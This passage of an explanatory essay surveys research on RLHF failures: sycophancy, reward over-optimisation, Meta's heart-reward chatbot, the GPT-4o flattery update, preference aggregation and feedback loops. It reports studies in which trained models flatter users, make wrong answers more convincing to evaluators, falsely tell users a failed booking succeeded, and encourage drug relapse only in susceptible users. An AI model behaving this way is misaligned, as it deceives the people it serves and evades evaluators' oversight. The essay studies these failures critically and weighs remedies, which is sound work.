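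The effect of training also depends on how likely the flattering reply was at the start. If a model gives that reply only once in 10,000 attempts, multiplying the odds by 58 still leaves its probability below 1%. A model that reliably gets a fact right therefore has some protection against learning to agree with users who get it wrong. It has less protection on a question like the one about the restaurant, where both kinds of reply are reasonably likely from the start.

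Random mistakes by careless raters partly cancel out, so the trouble comes from biases that raters share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites an analysis of existing preference data in which people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's views. It adds that raters working under the same conditions may be biased in the same direction. A quality check based on disagreement between raters would then miss the bias.

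Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward. They calculate the smallest penalty that keeps sycophancy from rising above its level in the starting model, so that training otherwise stays as close as possible to ordinary RLHF. This leaves in place any sycophancy the starting model already had. They measure sycophancy only when the user's belief is false, so someone has to know which beliefs are false.

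### When a higher reward means a worse answer

Raising a learned reward often improves a model's answers at first. If further increases in the reward make the answers worse by the standard the developer cares about, this is called reward over-optimisation. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes it as an extreme form of Goodhart's Law, the principle that a measure becomes less useful once someone optimises for it.

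Gao and colleagues traced this process in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human annotators, trained policies on other reward models that had learned from its preferences, and tracked the gold score as each policy moved away from its starting point. The gold score rose and then fell. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives the formula for the curve, here with its constants renamed:

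R(d) = d(a − b ln d)

R is the gain in the gold score, and d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the original. The constants a and b depend on the size of the reward model and how much data it learned from. With invented values of 2 for a and 1 for b, the gain peaks at about 2.7 when the KL divergence is 7.4. It falls to zero when the divergence reaches about 55, and beyond that the policy is worse than the original. The learned reward may keep rising the whole time, so developers can't rely on it to detect the decline.

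The 2024 study found the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on people's choices without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's preferences to measure quality, so neither experiment tracked the judgements of real people. Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the curve changes with the amount of preference data. The 2026 paper, which is about what can be achieved despite over-optimisation, still describes accurate scaling laws as an eventual goal.

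### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

Meta has tested a reward of this kind on real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot partly on Love reactions, the heart emoji that users of Meta AI can attach to a message. Only about one message in 1,000 receives a heart. The researchers chose hearts because new users who gave more of them were more likely to be active in their second week. They then trained a reward model on a million messages to predict which ones would receive a heart.

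They then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on three rewards, for helpfulness, safety and hearts. Three versions of the chatbot differed only in the weight given to hearts. Each answered at least a million prompts from users assigned to it at random.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
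| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness score came from a reward model trained on expert annotators' preferences. As it fell, the chatbot's tone became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. Users often give a heart as they end a conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as an average message to get one. The version that weighted hearts most heavily learned to say goodbye when nobody was leaving. When one user repeatedly typed gibberish, it said goodbye after every message. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Cursor's Composer, by contrast, had asked too many questions, because asking them avoided a penalty.

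The reward model had seemed very reliable beforehand because, across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts each version received. But the researchers had not trained any of those versions to raise the score, so they could not tell from this test what would happen when they did. Training for the score did bring in more hearts. The larger problem was that hearts measure only part of what makes an answer good. The reward model was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals because users seldom give refusals hearts. Han and colleagues regard the version with the lower weight as a healthy balance, and they suggest counting hearts only when an answer is already helpful.

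### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Users' ratings also played a part in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

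OpenAI published two explanations within a week. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, said that the update was meant to improve the model's default personality, but that the company had paid too much attention to short-term feedback and the answers had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), said that the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial when tested alone. One of them added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

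In this early assessment, OpenAI did not claim to have isolated the effect of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the change. It also said the ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

Before OpenAI released the update, automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable test results than to these impressions and released the update.

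The A/B test was a weak check for flattery because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the new reward. A model that wins approval by flattering people will do well on both. The testers, by contrast, had a view of how the model should behave that did not depend on whether users enjoyed it.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behavioural faults, including deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to its testers' impressions, let some users volunteer to try new versions early, and change how it uses feedback to favour long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is a better measure than an immediate thumbs-up, but someone may remain satisfied for years with advice that harmed them.

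### What flattering advice does to people

OpenAI said it had not fully recognised how many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens to such people. A later version, published in *Science* under the same title (Cheng and colleagues, 2026), has a third experiment and 2,405 participants in total.

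The researchers first compared 11 models, including GPT-4o, with human advisers. On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Readers of a Reddit forum had judged the writers of 2,000 posts to be in the wrong, but the models took the writer's side 51% of the time. In one case described by The Decoder, someone asked whether it was all right to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o told the user, "Your intention to clean up after yourselves is commendable", and blamed the park.

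In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute of this kind and read either a flattering reply or a critical one. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or a non-sycophantic one. Participants who received flattery felt more in the right, by about 62% and 43% in the imagined disputes and 25% in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by about 28% and 21% in the imagined disputes and 10% in the real ones.

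In the 2025 experiments, people nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher for quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. A developer who trained a model on these ratings would reward the replies that made people less willing to make amends. Whether the researchers said a reply came from a person or an AI made no significant difference to participants' judgements, so labelling AI replies is unlikely to solve the problem.

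Participants reported what they intended to do, but the study did not check whether they apologised. In the third experiment, nobody could independently judge who had been at fault. Still, the researchers found one likely reason for the effect. The sycophantic chatbot was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider their point of view. Johnson and colleagues count seeking out other perspectives among the skills of wisdom, and here the chatbot that did this less often got higher ratings.

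### Making wrong answers more convincing

Besides flattering people, a model can win undeserved approval by becoming better at arguing for wrong answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested for this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using tasks where they could check every answer.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question on a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students of computing or electronics had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct decisions and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

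The researchers applied standard RLHF to models with about 7 billion parameters. For the reading task, they trained one version with a reward model based on ordinary users' preferences in Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, and another with a reward model based on careful judgements of similar arguments. For programming, they rewarded the model for any program that passed the problem's two simplest tests, because students in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

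| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general user preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The last column covers only problems the model got wrong both before and after training, so it compares how persuasive the model's mistakes were. The evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading task with both versions of the model and spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF, so they were not simply being lazier.

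The reading model became better at inventing plausible evidence and stopped contradicting itself halfway through an argument. The programming model wrote code that was hard to follow, so the students had to rely on their own tests. One of its programs passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full test set. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

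When the researchers rewarded the model for correct answers instead, it gave more of them and misled people far less often. This suggests that the problem lay in the reward, not in reinforcement learning itself. The time limits probably also helped the model mislead people, but many of those whose ratings train chatbots spend less than three minutes on a comparison.

### Treating susceptible users differently

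A model that learns from its own users may be able to tell which of them are easy to please. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this with simulated users, since experimenting on real people would have been expensive and possibly unethical. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. In each round, it talked to the users, received ratings equivalent to a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and trained on the results.

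In one setting, users asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool, which they couldn't see, failed. They tended to give bad ratings if the model admitted this, and the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. Kongsilp's simulated customers also gave thanks for tasks that had failed, but in the booking setting the training rewarded the false report itself. In another setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drug use, and rated it well if it encouraged them. The chatbot learned to encourage them within a few rounds.

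Real users would not all respond like this, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment but made only 2% of users reward harmful encouragement. Background information suggested that these users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, while the others seemed independent. The model learned to give the first group harmful encouragement and continued to advise the others properly. Encouraging everyone would have lost the approval of the other 98%, so treating the two groups differently earned the highest reward. The researchers report that the model still did this when the background did not describe the susceptible users as gullible.

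Such behaviour is difficult to find with general tests. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with users of whom 2% were susceptible scored about the same as the original. When the researchers let a model trained this way reason before replying, it nearly always presented the harmful advice in its reasoning as being for the user's own good. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up 75% of the data, though it did improve scores on the standard tests.

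These results all depend on users who behaved as the researchers had instructed, so they cannot show how common the problem is in practice. But they do identify a risk that mostly doesn't arise with paid raters. A model usually knows nothing about the rater who will judge it, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. With users, it can tailor its tricks to the person, using the conversation and perhaps a memory of earlier ones.

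### Do newer models still seek approval?

The models in these two experiments had at most 27 billion parameters and are well out of date, but later evidence suggests the tendency persists. In 2026, Shapira's team examined a range of models and datasets. Gaps in reward between replies that agreed with users and replies that corrected them were common, and behaviour drifted in every configuration the team tested. They also cite a 2025 study that found sycophancy in leading systems. In the survey by Cheng's team, even the least sycophantic of the 11 models affirmed users far more often than people did. The misleading records that Shao and colleagues wrote also caused top models of 2025 to follow past approval without further training.

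More capable models should be less sycophantic about facts, because a model that gives the correct answer a high probability will produce few flattering replies for training to reinforce. But Shapira and colleagues cite several older studies in which larger models were more sycophantic than smaller ones, so size alone has not reliably prevented the problem. Sycophancy is even harder to prevent in personal advice, because there is often no correct answer.

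### Judging after the consequences

One remedy is to ask for feedback later. *RLHS* (Liang et al., 2025) introduced Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, in which evaluators rate advice only after seeing a simulation of its consequences. For example, someone who hears that a booking has succeeded might immediately give a good rating, but would probably change their mind after seeing a simulated traveller arrive at the airport without a ticket.

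Having people rate advice after they see a result removes a step that a model can exploit. If they rate it immediately, they have to predict how it will turn out, and a confident or flattering reply can distort the prediction. In simulations of three kinds of consultancy, and in experiments with people, Liang and colleagues found that users ended up better off with hindsight feedback than with ordinary RLHF and remained highly satisfied.

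The method works best when the consequences are easy to foresee, as with a failed booking or a product that lacks a promised feature. The researchers acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture events that unfold in many stages. For the woman with the redundancy payment, the simulation would have to predict whether the restaurant will survive and how a loss would affect her relationship with her brother. If the simulator overestimates restaurants' chances of survival, training will teach the adviser to overestimate them too.

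Hindsight also shows only what actually happened, and it can make reckless advice look good if the outcome was lucky. A simulation could reduce both problems by generating many possible futures, provided that it gives them realistic probabilities.

### Giving evaluators AI critics

Another remedy is to help people judge the answer itself by having an AI critic point out possible faults before they rate it. In the experiment by Wen's team, a student with ten minutes might not find the input that makes a tangled program fail, but if a critic suggested one, the student could run the program on it. In the reading task, a critic could quote the sentence in the passage that contradicts the model's argument. The person still decides, but checking a specific objection takes much less time than searching for one.

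Wen and colleagues call for research into such help and related methods, such as having two AI systems debate in front of a judge. But they note that most studies of these methods had not tested them on subtle, misleading errors. A critic can also make misleading objections, and a hurried evaluator may simply accept its verdict.

A critic also needs the relevant facts. If it reads only the conversation, it cannot detect that a booking failed, but it could if it also had the booking tool's log. When a reply gives personal advice, a critic can point out that the reply ignores the other person in the conflict, which would have helped against the flattery that Cheng's team studied, but it cannot settle how much weight the woman should give to her brother's hopes.

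In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, policies trained for many rounds against an AI judge, GPT-4o-mini. The judge filtered the training data by removing conversations it classified as harmful, with no human evaluator to assist. This often reduced harmful behaviour. The booking assistant, for example, stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but it began to discourage users from booking at all, for instance by questioning whether they really wanted to travel to New York in such weather. This was harder for the judge to recognise as harmful than an outright lie. In the therapy setting, the judge recognised most of the harmful replies, but the model still learned to produce them from the borderline conversations that remained.

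## Whose preferences does the system learn, and are they the right ones?

Critics and delayed ratings can help people judge answers more accurately, but a system that learns faithfully from accurate judgements can still pursue the wrong goal. People sometimes choose things they would rather not have, and an answer that suits most of them may seriously harm the rest. Their preferences also change over time, and the system itself may change them. Some researchers conclude that developers should not aim to satisfy preferences at all.

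### Choices that people regret

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, give the example of a party host deciding whether to refill a bowl of crisps that a guest has nearly finished. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may be hoping someone will take the bowl away. A host who goes only by what the guest eats can't tell which, and may make things worse by bringing more.

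An online platform is in the same position when it infers what users want from what they click and watch. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform only wants to make its users happy, so the harm in their model comes from misreading people, not from pursuing profit. They model each user as two selves. The impulsive self reacts to the current item and goes straight on to the next if it appeals. The considered self decides whether to open the platform, and can leave only when the impulsive self isn't hooked. The researchers treat the considered self's preferences as what the person really wants.

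Each item is worth v to the considered self while it is still interested, but costs W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. After each item, the considered self wants another with probability q, so on average it wants 1/(1 − q) items. Once it has had enough, the impulsive self may keep going, with probability p each time. The researchers call p the moreishness of the content. The averages are then:

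session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8, the user wants five items and gains five units from them. With no moreishness, the session ends there. When p is 0.5, the session lasts six items and the benefit falls to 4. When p is 0.8, it lasts nine items and the benefit is only 1. When p is five-sixths, the user sees ten items and gains nothing, and if p rises any further, the considered self will stop opening the platform. A company that gradually made its content more moreish would therefore see engagement double just before the user quit. If it had instead raised q to 0.9 with no moreishness, the session would also have lasted ten items, but the user would have gained ten units. The company can't distinguish these cases by session length alone.

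Engagement can still be a useful measure. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising engagement comes close to maximising benefit. To find out which kind of content it has, a platform can ask users how they felt about a session, or how long they had meant to stay. Surveys produce far less data than clicks, so the researchers suggest using them to learn when engagement is misleading. For example, if satisfaction rises with session length and then falls, the content is probably valuable but also moreish.

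*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared what people engage with and what they say they want. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 users of Twitter (now X). For each user, they collected the first ten tweets chosen by Twitter's algorithm and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as replying or lingering. Users answered questions about all of these tweets in random order. The table shows how the algorithm's choices differed from the recent tweets, in standard deviations.

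| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards political opponents | +0.24 |
| Readers' opinion of their political opponents | −0.17 |
| Whether readers wanted to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Whether readers wanted to see such political tweets | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments found that this ranking made people spend more time on the platform. But users liked its choices only very slightly better overall, and liked its political choices less. The audit covers one short period, so it can't show whether the effects last, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. Milli and colleagues cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram in which ranking algorithms had no significant effect on political hostility over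 periods of up to three months.

The researchers then reordered each user's twenty or so tweets by what the user had said they wanted. The top ten contained less anger and partisanship, almost entirely because they included fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards the user's opponents was about as common as before. Considered preferences may therefore be more reliable than impulsive ones without being wise, since people can deliberately choose not to hear from those who disagree with them. When the researchers added a standard of their own to what users had asked for, by breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell and users saw no more tweets from their own side.

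### When people want different things

Suppose 100 people compare two answers an assistant could give to a common question. Compared with answer B, answer A would leave 60 of them better off by 1 unit each and 40 worse off by 5 units each. If everyone chooses in their own interest, A wins by 60 to 40, even though it leaves the group worse off by 140 units (60 × 1 − 40 × 5 = −140). A reward model trained on these choices would score A higher. Comparisons record which answer people prefer but not how much it matters to them, so the model would give A the same advantage if the 40 lost only a tenth of a unit each, in which case A would leave the group 56 units better off.

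*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a similar example. A company trains a chatbot to advise students on applying to college, using feedback from its customers. Most of them have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This is slightly more convenient for most students, but those who need the grant may not learn how they could afford college. The students' income is hidden context, which is information that affects their choices but is not given to the reward model.

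The researchers prove that when hidden context affects people's choices, standard preference learning ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. In this setting, an answer's Borda count is essentially the average share of people who prefer it to each of the other answers. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs of answers. With only two answers, the rule simply follows the majority, but with more it can behave differently. For example:

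| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 people | A | B | C |
| 40 people | B | C | A |

Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and 60% prefer A to answer C. A's average win rate is then 60%. B wins only 40% of the time against A, but everyone prefers it to C, so its average is 70%. A reward model that ranks answers by average win rate, as the Borda count does, therefore puts B first, even though most people prefer A to either alternative. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) discusses this weakness of the Borda count and applies it to the RLHF objectives now in wide use.

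B may well be the better choice here, since nobody puts it last. But the developer probably never decided to use this rule, and its result depends on which other answers people happened to compare. Without C, A would have won. People can also gain by lying about their preferences. If the 60 people who prefer A pretended to like C more than B, B's average would fall to 40% and C's would rise to 50%, which would put A first. Borda voting is well known to be vulnerable to this tactic, and Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that people who give feedback may have a reason to misreport what they want.

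They also prove that no method can always recover the average benefit of each answer from comparisons alone, however many it has. They propose distributional preference learning to detect where hidden context matters. The reward model estimates a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score. A wide range suggests that people would disagree about the answer or judge it by different criteria.

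The researchers tested this on comparisons from Anthropic, the developer of Claude. People had judged which answer was more helpful in half of the comparisons and which was less harmful in the other half, but the model had no labels showing which was which. The test used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safety training. A standard reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25.1% of them. One version of the new model did so for 32.1% when it used average scores, but for only 13.4% when it ranked answers by the very bottom of their score ranges. Ranking by the bottom of the range, it picked the more helpful answer to ordinary prompts 66.2% of the time, compared with 68.2% for the standard model.

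Such caution could also protect the 40 people who would lose 5 units, but only if the model had learned that their loss was large. It can't learn this from a 60–40 split alone, because people who hardly care could produce the same split. Ranking by the worst score also gives a lot of influence to whoever objects most strongly, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They recommend that people examine the answers on which the model detects a conflict, and a person doing so could ask the 40 what they would lose.

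The outcome also depends on who gives the feedback. OpenAI's InstructGPT learned from about 40 contractors. Developers have since added thumbs-up ratings from ChatGPT users, hearts from Meta's users and the edits that programmers using Cursor keep. AI judges also now score many answers using rubrics. Users who never react have little influence on this feedback, and people who are affected without being users, such as the brother of a woman who gets advice about his restaurant, have none.

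Personalisation avoids some of these conflicts. If the assistant could give answer A to the 60 people who benefit from it and answer B to everyone else, the group would gain 60 units and nobody would lose. A college adviser could tell a student about the Pell Grant after learning that her family has little money. But personalisation doesn't help when one decision has to apply to everyone, such as which requests an assistant should refuse, or when an answer that suits the user harms someone else. It also makes the system depend heavily on one person's judgement, which may be poor at the time. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine a therapy chatbot trained to satisfy the current preferences of its user, Charlie. If Charlie approves of his own unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot may encourage them, even if he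 would otherwise have questioned them later.

### When the system changes what people want

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action changes the state of the world, and a fixed reward function scores the result. Carroll and colleagues add the person's state of mind, θ, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can change θ as well as the world, and the same action may get different scores under different values of θ. When no policy is best according to every state of mind the person could reach, someone has to decide which states of mind should count.

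In one of their examples, an AI system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories and would score the first one −100, but seeing it makes him a conspiracy theorist, and he then scores each later one +100. If leaving him alone scores zero, showing him one theory per step gives a total of −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three. A system that adds up Bob's reactions over three or more steps therefore does best by converting him. It doesn't have to lie to him about how satisfied he will be, because he really will want more. With millions of users, the same incentive could narrow the range of opinion.

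Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide whose judgement should count. The table gives the appeal of each and one way it can go wrong.

| Whose judgement counts | Why it is appealing | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | They are the one living through it | Converting Bob pays off after three steps |
| The person's at the end | People often judge better in retrospect | Converting Bob pays off after a single step |
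| The person's at the start | Later changes of mind don't count, so there seems no reason to cause them | If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist, the system keeps him one |
| The person's as it would have developed without the system | It allows for ordinary changes of mind | The system can't help people improve on how they would have developed anyway |
| The person's at each moment, with no influence allowed | It directly forbids changing the person | The system may be able to do almost nothing |
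| The person's now, looking only one step ahead | The system can't plan to change the person later | Clickbait still pays, and the system is less capable |
| That of one state of mind the developer considers correct | It works well if the developer is right | The developer has to choose, and pursuing it may still change the person |
| That of every state of mind the person could reach | By none of them is the person worse off than without the system | Doing nothing may be the only action that qualifies |

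Some influence is good, which makes the choice harder. If a music teacher persuades a reluctant child to practise until the child comes to love the piano, the scores could be the same as Bob's. Carroll and colleagues observe that changing only the story in an example like Bob's can make the influence seem desirable. The formula alone therefore can't be used to tell which influences are legitimate.

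They compare standard RLHF for chatbots to using the person's judgement at the end, because people rate an answer after it has had a chance to persuade them. This gives them another explanation of sycophancy. Waiting for the consequences before asking for a rating has the same weakness. If the woman invests her redundancy payment and spends three years helping in the restaurant, she may become someone who would never give it up. She would then rate the advice highly, even if the life it led to would have horrified her when she asked for it.

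More frequent retraining solves only part of the problem. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) criticises the usual preference-training methods for relying on what people wanted when the developer collected the data. A system that kept learning after release, as Cursor's Composer does, would have more recent information. But once Bob has become a conspiracy theorist, he will ask for more conspiracy theories, and retraining the system on his latest feedback will keep him a conspiracy theorist.

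Carroll and colleagues think developers face a difficult trade-off. If a system gives only help that is clearly good from every point of view, it may do very little. Otherwise, someone has to decide which kinds of influence are acceptable and risk being wrong. Their examples are simple and assume that the system knows how a person would judge every action in each state of mind. They argue that this assumption strengthens their conclusion, since the problem remains even with perfect information about what people want. Still, they are cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without a theory of how to treat someone whose preferences change.

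### Standards instead of preferences

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong target. People construct their preferences from reasons and values, and often have no settled preference until they have to choose. A reward model that gives each answer a single number leaves out those reasons and assumes that one scale can measure values as different as loyalty and security. The paper therefore proposes limiting reward learning to narrow tasks where people are willing to trade off one value against another.

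For other tasks, they propose standards suited to the system's social role. A tutoring system would have to meet the standards of a good tutor, and a general-purpose assistant those of a good assistant. Everyone with a stake in the system would negotiate these standards. There would then be many systems, each following the norms agreed on for it, instead of one system that tried to satisfy the combined preferences of humanity.

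On this view, much of the feedback that developers already collect consists of judgments rather than preferences. A contractor who compares two answers is usually judging which is better as an answer from an assistant, and may not want either for herself. InstructGPT's contractors, for example, applied different priorities in training and in the final evaluation. Also on this view, whether to mention the Pell Grant depends less on how many students want to read about it than on whether a good college adviser would mention it to someone who might need it.

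Johnson and colleagues are also wary of aligning AI with what people currently value. They point out that people disagree about whether a system should simply give accurate information or also avoid reinforcing harmful stereotypes, and about how much happiness matters compared with liberty. Values have changed profoundly even in recent history, so today's may not be the right ones. A powerful system built around today's values could make them harder to question and hold back social progress. Carroll and colleagues found a similar danger on a smaller scale when a system that served Bob's starting preferences kept him a conspiracy theorist.

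Johnson and colleagues would therefore give AI systems wise strategies instead of a fixed set of values. One possible strategy is a bias towards inaction, in which the system holds back if any of several conflicting norms would class an action as harmful. The system would need metacognition to regulate this strategy, by finding out what the conflicting views are and avoiding overconfidence about them. They also want institutions such as governments and markets to shape how AI affects society, as they already do for people with conflicting interests. Values could then keep developing as people adjusted their general principles and their judgements of particular cases until the two were consistent.

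But someone still has to choose the standards or strategies. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would have the people affected agree on them, but somebody must decide who counts as affected and what to do if they can't agree. Choosing standards is easier for established roles, where people may already broadly agree on what a good tutor or pharmacist does. But a general-purpose assistant may act as tutor, doctor and friend in the same conversation, and the standards for those roles can conflict. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present their paper as a review and a research agenda, not as a decisive argument.

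Wise strategies involve similar choices about whose views count. A bias towards inaction depends on what counts as harm and whose norms the system consults. When a teenager asks about contraception, some people think it harmful to answer and others think it harmful to refuse, so refusing is not neutral. Learning about both views would help the system understand the disagreement, but it would still have to answer or refuse. Institutions can settle such questions publicly and revise their decisions later, but they may be slow or serve some groups better than others.

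The objection is sound, but it applies equally to learning from preferences. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* argues that every such training objective contains a rule for making collective decisions, whether or not its designers think of it that way. A developer who trains on comparisons has already decided whose choices to include, and usually combines them with something like the Borda count. When the standards are written down, people can at least see and dispute the developer's choices, though the system may still satisfy the wording of the standards without meeting their purpose.

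People may also find it easier to agree on how an adviser should behave than on what the client should value. Some would tell the woman to support her brother and others would tell her to protect her savings, but both could probably accept a standard that required the adviser to be open about the risks and about what he does not know.

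## How can a learning system's mistakes confirm themselves?

Early in the twentieth century, a New York physician became famous for diagnosing typhoid fever before his patients had any symptoms. He felt around their tongues with his hands, and they repeatedly went on to develop the disease. According to Margin Notes, an online collection of book notes, he was infecting the patients himself because he did not wash his hands. Isegoria's blog post *It frequently bred confidence but not skill* retells the story, which comes from Robin Hogarth.

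His feedback was clear, and every new case gave him more reason to trust his method. To find the mistake, he would have needed different evidence, such as what happened to patients he had judged infected but had not touched.

A machine can make the same kind of mistake in a feedback loop, where its outputs shape the data or people it later learns from. Its choices may leave a false belief untested. Its predictions may change what it is trying to predict, or it may influence the people whose judgements it learns from. In each case, accurate records can still mislead it.

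### Evidence that a learner never collects

Suppose a learner has two ways of doing a task. It knows from long experience that option A works 50% of the time. Option B works 60% of the time, but the learner doesn't know this. If B fails the first time the learner tries it, the learner rates it below A and never uses it again. Four in ten such learners will therefore give up the better option after one unlucky result.

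Trying B more often reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. After ten trials, about 17% of learners will have seen B succeed four times or fewer and will still rate it below A. After 100 trials, just under 2% will still rate B below A.

Overestimates tend to correct themselves. If B works only 40% of the time but succeeds on the first try, the learner keeps using it, sees it fail more often than A, and goes back to A. But the learner can stay too pessimistic about an underrated option indefinitely, because it stops choosing that option and so gets no new evidence about it.

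A chatbot trained on its users' reactions could have this problem too. If it has learned to flatter people and gives a warning in less than 2% of cases, few users will rate a warning, so it will collect little evidence that they might welcome one.

*Self-Evolving Algorithm-Design Agents* (2026) describes a related problem in systems that use a language model to invent algorithms. These systems add some of the model's earlier algorithms, with feedback, to the prompt before the model tries again. The paper suggests that when the best algorithm requires specialised knowledge, these examples can make the model less likely to write it. In tests with Qwen3-8B, two such systems did worse than the model on its own and didn't improve as the search went on. These results are consistent with the explanation but don't prove it.

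### Borrowers who never get the chance to repay

Lenders face the same difficulty, because they find out whether people repay only if they lend to them. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, give similar examples. An employer finds out how well people perform only if it hires them, and a parole system finds out whether prisoners reoffend only if it releases them.

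Suppose a bank earns £500 on each loan that a borrower repays and loses £5,000 on each default. It breaks even if about 91% of borrowers repay. Its model predicts that only 85% of applicants in a new line of work would repay, so it rejects them all. If 95% would really have repaid, the bank has given up an average of £225 per loan, but its records won't reveal this because it never sees whether rejected applicants would have repaid. The model's predictions for accepted applicants may still be excellent. If the model had instead overestimated repayment and the bank had made the loans, defaults would eventually have exposed the mistake.

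The usual remedy is exploration, which means choosing an option that currently looks worse to learn about it. The bank could lend to 100 randomly chosen applicants it would normally reject. If its model was right and only 85% repay, the bank loses £32,500 on the trial. If 95% repay, it makes £22,500 and can profitably lend to similar applicants from then on. The choice has to be random because if loan officers picked the most promising applicants, the bank would learn little about the rest.

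Exploration is most useful when a learner will face the same choice many times. In the two-option example, if B works only 40% of the time, trying it ten times loses one success on average. If B works 60% of the time, a learner that sticks with A loses 100 successes over the next 1,000 tasks.

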